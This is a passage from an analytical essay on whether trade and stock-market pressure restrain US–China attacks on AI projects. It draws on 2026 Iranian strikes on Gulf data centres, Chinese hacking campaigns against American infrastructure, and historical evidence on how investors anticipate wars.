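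The first case is milder than the sell-off of October 2025, and the third is somewhat worse than the four days in April. The losses might be smaller now that investors are less optimistic. Technology shares cost more than 32 times the profits analysts expected over the following year in October 2025, but only 17 times by 5 November 2026.

Falling share prices would then reduce spending. A common rule of thumb is that households spend about three cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. By that rule, a loss of $2.5 trillion would cut spending by $75 billion, or about 0.24 per cent of a $31 trillion economy. The cut would be smaller if foreigners own many of the shares. It would be larger if American consumers have come to rely on the stock market. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that consumers do rely on it, because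 their spending has recently grown much faster than wages.

Companies might also invest less. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in information-processing equipment grew at 37.4 per cent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But economists' estimates of AI's direct share of growth in 2025 range from 92 per cent to almost nothing, as The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports. The low estimates subtract imports, and computing equipment, much of it made in Asia, makes up about three-quarters of the cost of a data centre.

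Annual spending on AI has risen by about 1.2 per cent of national income since early 2020, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. If a strike frightened companies into cancelling all of that increase, and all the computing equipment came from abroad, the direct fall in American output would be only about 0.3 per cent. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the remaining loss.

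If Treasury yields fell, as they did on 5 November 2026, a fall in the markets would put less pressure on Washington than the sell-off of April 2025 did. The war with Iran raised yields because it raised oil prices and threatened inflation. A strike on a data centre would not necessarily have the same effect, unless it led to an embargo or a wider war.

### China's defences against its own markets

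A Chinese leader has more ways to resist pressure from investors. When share prices in Shanghai fell by about a third within a month in 2015, the government suspended new listings, banned large shareholders from selling for six months and had state-backed funds buy shares. On 7 April 2025, as the tariff dispute worsened, mainland shares fell about 7 per cent. Central Huijin, a state investment fund, announced that it was buying shares, and prices recovered within about a month.

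Chinese savers also can't easily move their money abroad, because each person may buy only $50,000 of foreign currency a year. Many therefore keep it in Chinese banks, which buy large amounts of government bonds. Yields on those bonds fell in April 2025, while American yields were rising. Shares matter less to Chinese households, since most of their wealth is in property and bank deposits.

These defences have limits. Share prices in Shanghai fell again in August 2015 despite official buying, and China's foreign reserves shrank by about $1 trillion between mid-2014 and early 2017 as money left the country. Beijing also has less control over prices in Hong Kong, where shares fell 13 per cent on 7 April 2025, or in New York, where Alibaba's shares also trade. Buying an exporter's shares also doesn't replace the American customers it has lost.

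Market pressure is therefore probably weaker and slower in China, though it is hard to be sure because Xi does not discuss share prices with reporters as Trump does. If so, considering markets alone, a Chinese threat to attack an American data centre is more credible than an American threat to attack a Chinese one.

### Do investors see wars coming?

Markets could warn a leader before an attack if prices fell as the danger grew, but investors have a poor record of predicting wars. The historian Niall Ferguson found that political crises tended to push down the London prices of the European great powers' bonds until about 1880, but that the effect then faded. Prices hardly moved for more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. Then Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum, and so many people tried to sell that the London Stock Exchange closed on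 31 July.

Investors may have grown complacent because earlier crises, including the one over Agadir in 1911, had ended peacefully. Thomas Chadefaux used bond yields to study wars between 1816 and 2007 in *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017), and found that investors in these cases also tended to underestimate the risk before a war began and to react with surprise once it had.

These findings may slightly understate how well investors foresee wars. If rising yields frighten two governments into a compromise, there is no war for historians to study. The wars that do happen would then include a disproportionate number that investors missed.

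Investors anticipate a war better when a government prepares for it in public. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the economists Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz compared share prices with a betting site's odds that Saddam Hussein would lose power. They estimated that each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability of war lowered the S&P 500 by about 1.5 per cent. President George W. Bush invaded even though he could see these losses for months beforehand.

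An attack on an AI project would give investors much less notice. A state that plans to corrupt a training run or fire a missile wants to surprise the target, so it has to surprise the markets too. Its leaders would have to guess how far prices might fall, and Trump's remarks about Iran suggest that such guesses can be very wrong.

Investors who expect a leader to back down may also sell too little, which weakens the warning he gets from the market. After April 2025, traders bought shares when Trump made a threat, and called this the "TACO trade", short for "Trump always chickens out". Many of them saw his 100 per cent tariff in October as a bargaining chip. On 26 March 2026 he said the market's reaction to the Iran war was milder than he had expected, according to Semafor's *US stocks see worst day since Iran conflict began*. He still extended the pause in strikes on Iran's energy plants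 a few hours later, so the mild reaction did not embolden him that day.

### Threats that work through the markets

A government that worries about share prices is easier to coerce, because a rival can lower them without destroying anything. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022), by the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello, uses newspaper articles to track international tension since 1900. It finds that both threats of conflict and actual conflict tend to come before falls in investment. If China publicly threatened American data centres, American companies could lose a lot of money before any attack.

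Iran has already shown how economic damage can put pressure on a leader. Bernstein wrote in March that Iran had found "a highly effective pressure point" in restricting the flow of oil. Raw Story's *Trump angered by suggestion Iran now has leverage over him* (2026) reports that when a reporter suggested to Trump in June that his negotiating tactics might be giving Iran leverage over him, he called the idea "so stupid". But a week earlier he had said publicly that fear of an economic catastrophe had made him want peace.

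In the invented example, a threat worked when the target had 15 to lose and the threatener 5, and it failed when these losses were reversed. If American leaders care more about their markets than Chinese leaders do about theirs, Chinese threats against AI projects would resemble the threat that worked, and American threats the one that failed. China might still hesitate to make such a threat in public, because its own companies' shares would fall too. Repeated threats would have less effect as investors learned to ignore them.

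Another reason to doubt that such threats would stop an American AI project is that a president who gave in to China could cause the crash he was trying to avoid. Share prices rose when Trump backed down by pausing his tariffs and postponing strikes on Iran, but they might not rise if he halted an AI project. Much of the value of the largest American companies depends on AI, and on 5 November 2026 technology shares lost trillions of dollars in value because investors feared that data centres might be built more slowly.

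## Has trade held back real attacks on data centres and networks?

In 2026, trade did not stop Iran from attacking data centres in the United Arab Emirates, its largest source of imports. Between the United States and China, trade has not stopped hackers from breaking into networks, but it seems to have made Washington less willing to punish them. Neither country is known to have damaged the other's data centres.

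### The attacks in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Emirates, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Banking, payment and delivery apps stopped working across the region. RUSI thinks Iran very likely aimed at both sites, because its drones had hit other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is hard to miss.

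A third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, but it is less clear that Iran meant to hit it. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that a drone landed nearby. *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* (RUSI and Desmarais, 2026) attributes the damage to debris from another strike. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the attack was deliberate, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Just Security, an American law journal, reports that Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, wanted to find out how the data centres supported enemy operations. A strike would probably reveal little about that unless Iran could see which enemy systems failed afterwards.

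News reports called these the first physical attacks on data centres. That is probably true of commercial cloud services, but Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had aimed a cruise missile at a Ukrainian government data centre early in its invasion.

On 11 March a missile hit a Tehran data centre belonging to Iran's state-owned Bank Sepah. The Jerusalem Post reported that the bank pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces and was processing them at the time. A CNN article, republished by Egypt Independent as *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), later said that the United States had attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's strikes. If it meant this attack, the claim is too definite, because the Indian broadcaster NDTV says only that American or Israeli forces apparently fired the missile. IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran,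 IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) reports that an Iranian military spokesman said the strike gave the Guards a "free hand" to attack economic targets.

The same day, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* counts six IBM sites, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The list also included ordinary offices, such as Palantir's in Tel Aviv. Many reports attribute it to the Guards, who have ties to Tasnim, but the agency cited no source, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. On 31 March the Guards themselves threatened a longer list of companies, including Apple, Tesla and JPMorgan Chase, and told people within a kilometre of their facilities to leave,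 The Next Web (2026) reports.

The attack most like those MAIM describes came on 5 April. Fars said an American-Israeli strike had hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, which supported Iran's AI platform and thousands of other digital services (Anews, *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital*, 2026). It is unclear whether the attackers wanted to stop Iranian AI research. Nobody thought Iran was close to superintelligence, and the university was one target among many.

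A ceasefire followed in April, and Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but fighting resumed. On 21 July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody could verify this at the time. Satellite images later confirmed damage at two sites, Askar and Zallaq, but not its extent, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*. The Askar site belongs to Bahrain's telephone company, which hosts Amazon's equipment.

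The Guards said they carried out the July attack because Amazon served American military intelligence, and to avenge a 19 July American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear plant, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*. But the conflict monitor ACLED, cited by Clubic, dates the first hit on Askar to 18 July, so revenge for Darkhovin cannot explain that hit.

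| Date in 2026 | Site | Attacker | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | two Amazon data centres, Emirates | Iran | motive |
| 1 March | Amazon data centre, Bahrain | Iran | whether Iran aimed at it |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah, Tehran | United States or Israel | which of them fired |
| 1 April | Amazon data centre, Bahrain | Iran | few details published |
| 2 April | Oracle data centre, Dubai | Iran | only Iranian media claim it |
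| 5 April | Sharif University, Tehran | United States and Israel | only Iranian media describe it |
| 18–24 July | two sites hosting Amazon, Bahrain | Iran | extent of the damage |

The early April dates for Bahrain and Dubai come from NDTV. CNN also mentions an attack in Bahrain on 30 April, but this looks like a mistake. Amazon announced that day that repairs would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

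### Why didn't trade with the Emirates protect them?

Iran had a lot of trade with the Emirates to lose. According to Iranian customs figures, in the year to March 2025 it imported about $22 billion of goods from the Emirates, some 30 per cent of all its imports, and sold about $7 billion of non-oil goods there. This trade equalled roughly 7 per cent of Iran's national income and 5 per cent of the Emirates'. Oneal and Russett's measure of interdependence uses the lower of the two shares. For the United States and China in 2024, the lower share was about 2 per cent, so by this measure Iran and the Emirates were more than twice as interdependent.

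That comparison overstates the Emirates' stake in the trade. Much of what Dubai sold to Iran came from China and elsewhere, and Emirati merchants earned only a margin on it. Trade with Iran was also less than 4 per cent of the Emirates' non-oil foreign trade. But Iran relied on Dubai for goods that Western sanctions made hard to buy directly. Iran was therefore more vulnerable, and by Keohane and Nye's reasoning it should have been more cautious.

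However, the war had already begun, and Iran's government was fighting for survival. The bombing killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and Anews put the Iranian death toll at over 1,340 by early April. In the invented example, trade mattered less as the feared loss grew, and Iran's government faced possible destruction, which is about the largest loss a government can fear.

Iran could also expect much of the trade to stop whatever it did, because the United Nations had reimposed sanctions in September 2025 and a war in the Gulf was bound to disrupt shipping. Iran therefore had little reason for restraint under Copeland's theory.

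Even if Iran's leaders did care about the trade, it gave them no reason to spare data centres in particular. Any attack on the Emirates would put the trade at risk, and Iran was already attacking airports, hotels and oil facilities there, so sparing two Amazon buildings would have done little to preserve good relations with Dubai's merchants. Trade can discourage a state from starting to attack a partner, but once the attacks have begun, each additional target puts little more trade at risk.

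Iran may have treated the data centres of Chinese companies differently because of its trade with China. Alibaba and other Chinese companies have a small but growing presence in the Gulf, and RUSI points out that attacking any foreign company's data centre could have damaged the region's reputation with investors. Yet all 29 sites on the March list belonged to American companies, and nobody seems to have reported an Iranian attack on a Chinese data centre. China buys around nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports, which gave Iran a strong reason not to anger it. But China was also not at war with Iran and did not provide cloud services to the Pentagon, so the oil trade may have had nothing to do with Iran's choice of targets.

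### Economic damage as a motive

The theory that trade prevents attacks assumes that the attacker shares the economic loss. Iran shared very little of Amazon's loss, because the United States and Iran traded only about $100 million of goods in 2024 and Iranians do not generally own American technology shares.

RUSI suggests three reasons why Iran might have chosen these targets, and thinks it may have had more than one. The first was to impose economic costs. The Gulf states have attracted billions of dollars of investment by presenting themselves as safe and neutral, and an attack undermines that reputation. Attacking an American company also puts pressure on President Trump, because technology companies account for so much of the American stock market. The second was to hinder the American and Israeli armed forces or learn how they used the data centres. The third was to disrupt daily life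 and show people in the Gulf that the war could reach them.

RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the American or Israeli military used these buildings. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the sites were used for military work and whether the attacks hindered any military. That makes economic damage a more plausible motive than Iran's official explanation suggests. But Iran's suspicion had some basis. Amazon is one of the companies in a $9 billion cloud programme for the American military, and Kahn reports that the military ran Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work.

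The July attacks fit the economic explanation less well. Amazon's cloud services in Bahrain had already gone offline in April, so Iran hit a facility that most customers had left. Iran may have wanted to prevent repairs or show that it could still reach an American company.

In November, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-owned data centres in the Middle East if the United States resumed its attacks, and named economic damage as the aim. He said that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*) and predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*).

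The prediction is surely exaggerated. The attacks in March caused only local disruption, and Rezaei had in mind sites that were still under construction. Investors might still react sharply, since they did in November 2026 over fears that American data centres would be delayed.

Interdependence makes this kind of threat more credible, because the more the American economy relies on AI, the more Iran can harm it while losing little itself. The American navy was also blockading Iran when Rezaei spoke, so Iran had less trade left to protect. In the invented example, a threatener with no trade to lose would attack if it put the chance of disaster above 40 per cent. If it also counted its enemy's loss of 10 as a gain, it would attack if it put that chance above 20 per cent.

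The Gulf's economic ties to the United States may have attracted the attacks. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned AI investment there into a loyalty test. To receive American chips, the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain had to remove Huawei equipment and give up Chinese technology. G42 was later one of only two non-American companies on the Guards' longer target list. The deals also gave Iran more American property to attack, although it could have attacked American allies without them.

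### What the attacks did to insurance and investment

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (May 2026) that Iran had wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf's AI projects and had failed. He says the region still has cheap energy, a good location for serving South Asia and East Africa, and state investment funds that can wait decades for a return. Brookfield, a large investment company, confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. American cloud companies were mostly waiting to see how the war ended, but Gulf governments often pay for construction, which limits the companies' risk.

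Soliman also cites the performance of the Gulf's air defences as evidence that defending data centres is feasible. By 6 May, 253 of the 5,208 drones and 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles that Iran had launched had got through. The same figures can support a gloomier view, because if each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, a group of 50 aimed at one data centre has about a 92 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. A Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a large AI data centre costs billions.

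Soliman wrote before the July attacks. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to its Bahrain operations or to one of its three data-centre zones in the Emirates, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the service failed, and Amazon was helping the rest. The Emirates was also revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering underground and blast-resistant buildings spread over several sites.

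Insurance became more expensive too, where companies could get it. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were reconsidering whether to build, and that some insurers would not cover certain risks. CSIS suggests that the American government act as a backup insurer if private policies don't pay for acts of war. It also wants the government to announce that it will treat an attack on a critical American company as an attack on the United States.

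So far the attacks seem to have made Gulf AI projects more expensive and delayed some of them without ending them. If Iran wanted to drive the industry out, that is a poor result, though a reasonable one for a few drones. The projects' owners have also learned to spread work between sites, so an attacker would have less to gain next time.

The Gulf case is weak evidence of how the United States and China would treat each other's AI projects in peacetime. Iran was already at war, had almost no trade with the United States, and could not threaten it with nuclear weapons. The sites it hit ran ordinary business services, and none is known to have been training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The Emirates did not threaten Iran's survival by hosting them. The case does show that a state at war can attack commercial data centres in a country it trades with heavily, and that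 economic value can make them more attractive targets.

### Chinese hackers in American networks

The evidence on the United States and China is about hacking. American agencies attribute two large campaigns to the Chinese government, which denies involvement in both.

Microsoft made the first campaign public in 2023 and called the group behind it Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and other agencies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers mostly used the companies' own administrative tools, which made them hard to notice. They took little of the information that spies usually want, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war.

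The agencies did not describe any AI companies among the victims, but data centres depend on the services those victims provide. Most data centres have generators for a power cut, but these need fuel deliveries if the cut lasts. Someone with access to the systems of electricity and water companies could therefore stop a training run without entering an AI company's network.

Salt Typhoon, which became public in autumn 2024, was mainly an espionage campaign. Hackers broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies, including AT&T and Verizon. They collected records of who had called whom, reached the systems that companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, and targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the election campaign. By August 2025 the FBI had counted at least 200 American victims and others in some 80 countries. The news site Nextgov reported that American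 agencies thought the hackers had probably also compromised Digital Realty, one of the world's largest data-centre operators. The hackers could have entered its network without reaching the computers its tenants run there.

Neither campaign is evidence that trade discourages intrusion. Volt Typhoon already had access to some American companies in 2022, when goods trade between the United States and China reached a record of about $690 billion. Trade did not restrain American spies either. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's network. In October 2025 China also accused the agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's national time, but the United States has not confirmed this.

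One would expect this if hidden attacks put little trade at risk. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both became public, exposing China to retaliation, but the punishment was mild.

### The sanctions that Washington reportedly dropped

In January 2025, three days before President Biden left office, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a company in Sichuan that it said had taken part in Salt Typhoon. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Trump administration had planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon against China's Ministry of State Security, the main civilian spy agency, but had halted them to avoid endangering the trade truce. The newspaper reported that the administration would also hold back major new export controls.

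The report is credible but hard to confirm. It relied on unnamed current and former officials, and the administration had never announced the sanctions, so it had no public decision to reverse. But the account fits the administration's wish to protect the truce after its experience with rare earths. The restraint on export controls lasted less than a year, until Washington issued its rules on foreign data centres in November 2026.

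Trade may not have been the only reason for a mild response. Governments often tolerate espionage because they practise it themselves. After Chinese hackers stole the records of more than 20 million people from the American government's personnel office, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said in 2015 that one almost had to salute them and that the United States would have done the same. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission also withdrew cybersecurity requirements that it had adopted for telephone companies after Salt Typhoon. The companies had opposed the requirements, so not every weak response to the hacking was meant to please China.

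If the Financial Times is right, trade restrained the victim more than the intruder. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the truce gave their spying some protection, at least while the United States needed Chinese magnets. This would be a small example of what Morrow argues.

An earlier case suggests that a threat to economic ties can sometimes restrain the intruder too. In 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen trade secrets. Shortly before the sanctions were due, and days before Xi Jinping's state visit, Chinese officials came to Washington to negotiate. Xi and Obama then agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions into companies had fallen sharply by 2016.

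The agreement cannot have caused all of the decline, because FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought Xi's military reforms and growing public exposure had contributed. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the agreement. It also did not cover spying for national security, and either government would presumably cite national security to justify stealing plans for superintelligence. Economic pressure may work best against theft for profit, where the gain and the punishment are both financial.

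### From access to sabotage

The intruders in American power and water networks are not known to have switched anything off. If the American agencies are right about the intruders' purpose, China has for years been able to cause serious disruption and has chosen not to. The risk of losing trade could be part of the reason, because a blackout would probably provoke sanctions.

But China may be saving the access for a war. An attacker can use such access only once before the victim finds and closes it, so a blackout in peacetime would waste it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. American officials took this as a warning. If they were right, the access already serves as a threat, and China gains more by not causing a blackout.

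No well-documented case seems to exist of a state sabotaging a leading AI developer's training run. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because sabotage could be mistaken for one of the ordinary technical failures that often affect training runs, and a company that did find an intruder might prefer not to tell investors or rivals. Spies may also see little point in sabotage while they can still copy a developer's work, since a ruined model would be useless to them.

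### Which attacks has trade restrained?

The US–China record most resembles one possible effect of economic costs, a shift towards less costly forms of attack. Neither country has bombed the other's data centres or openly shut them down, but espionage and hidden access to networks have continued. Trade may not have caused this pattern, because the United States and the Soviet Union behaved similarly during the Cold War while trading very little. They spied on each other constantly but did not bomb each other's laboratories. Nuclear weapons could explain the restraint in both cases.

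The Gulf attacks show that trade can fail to prevent even missile and drone strikes once a war has started. No case tests whether trade deters an open but limited peacetime attack on a major trading partner's AI project, where it might have the most influence. The nearest evidence is the lack of disruption in American power networks, but fear of losing trade is only one of several possible explanations.

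The evidence that trade restrains punishment for spying is better, though it rests largely on one newspaper's report. A government might be less forgiving of sabotage. A telephone company still has its records after spies copy them, but a ruined training run could cost an AI developer hundreds of millions of dollars and set it back months. The developer would have good reason to demand a response, and Washington could not easily dismiss the loss as ordinary espionage.
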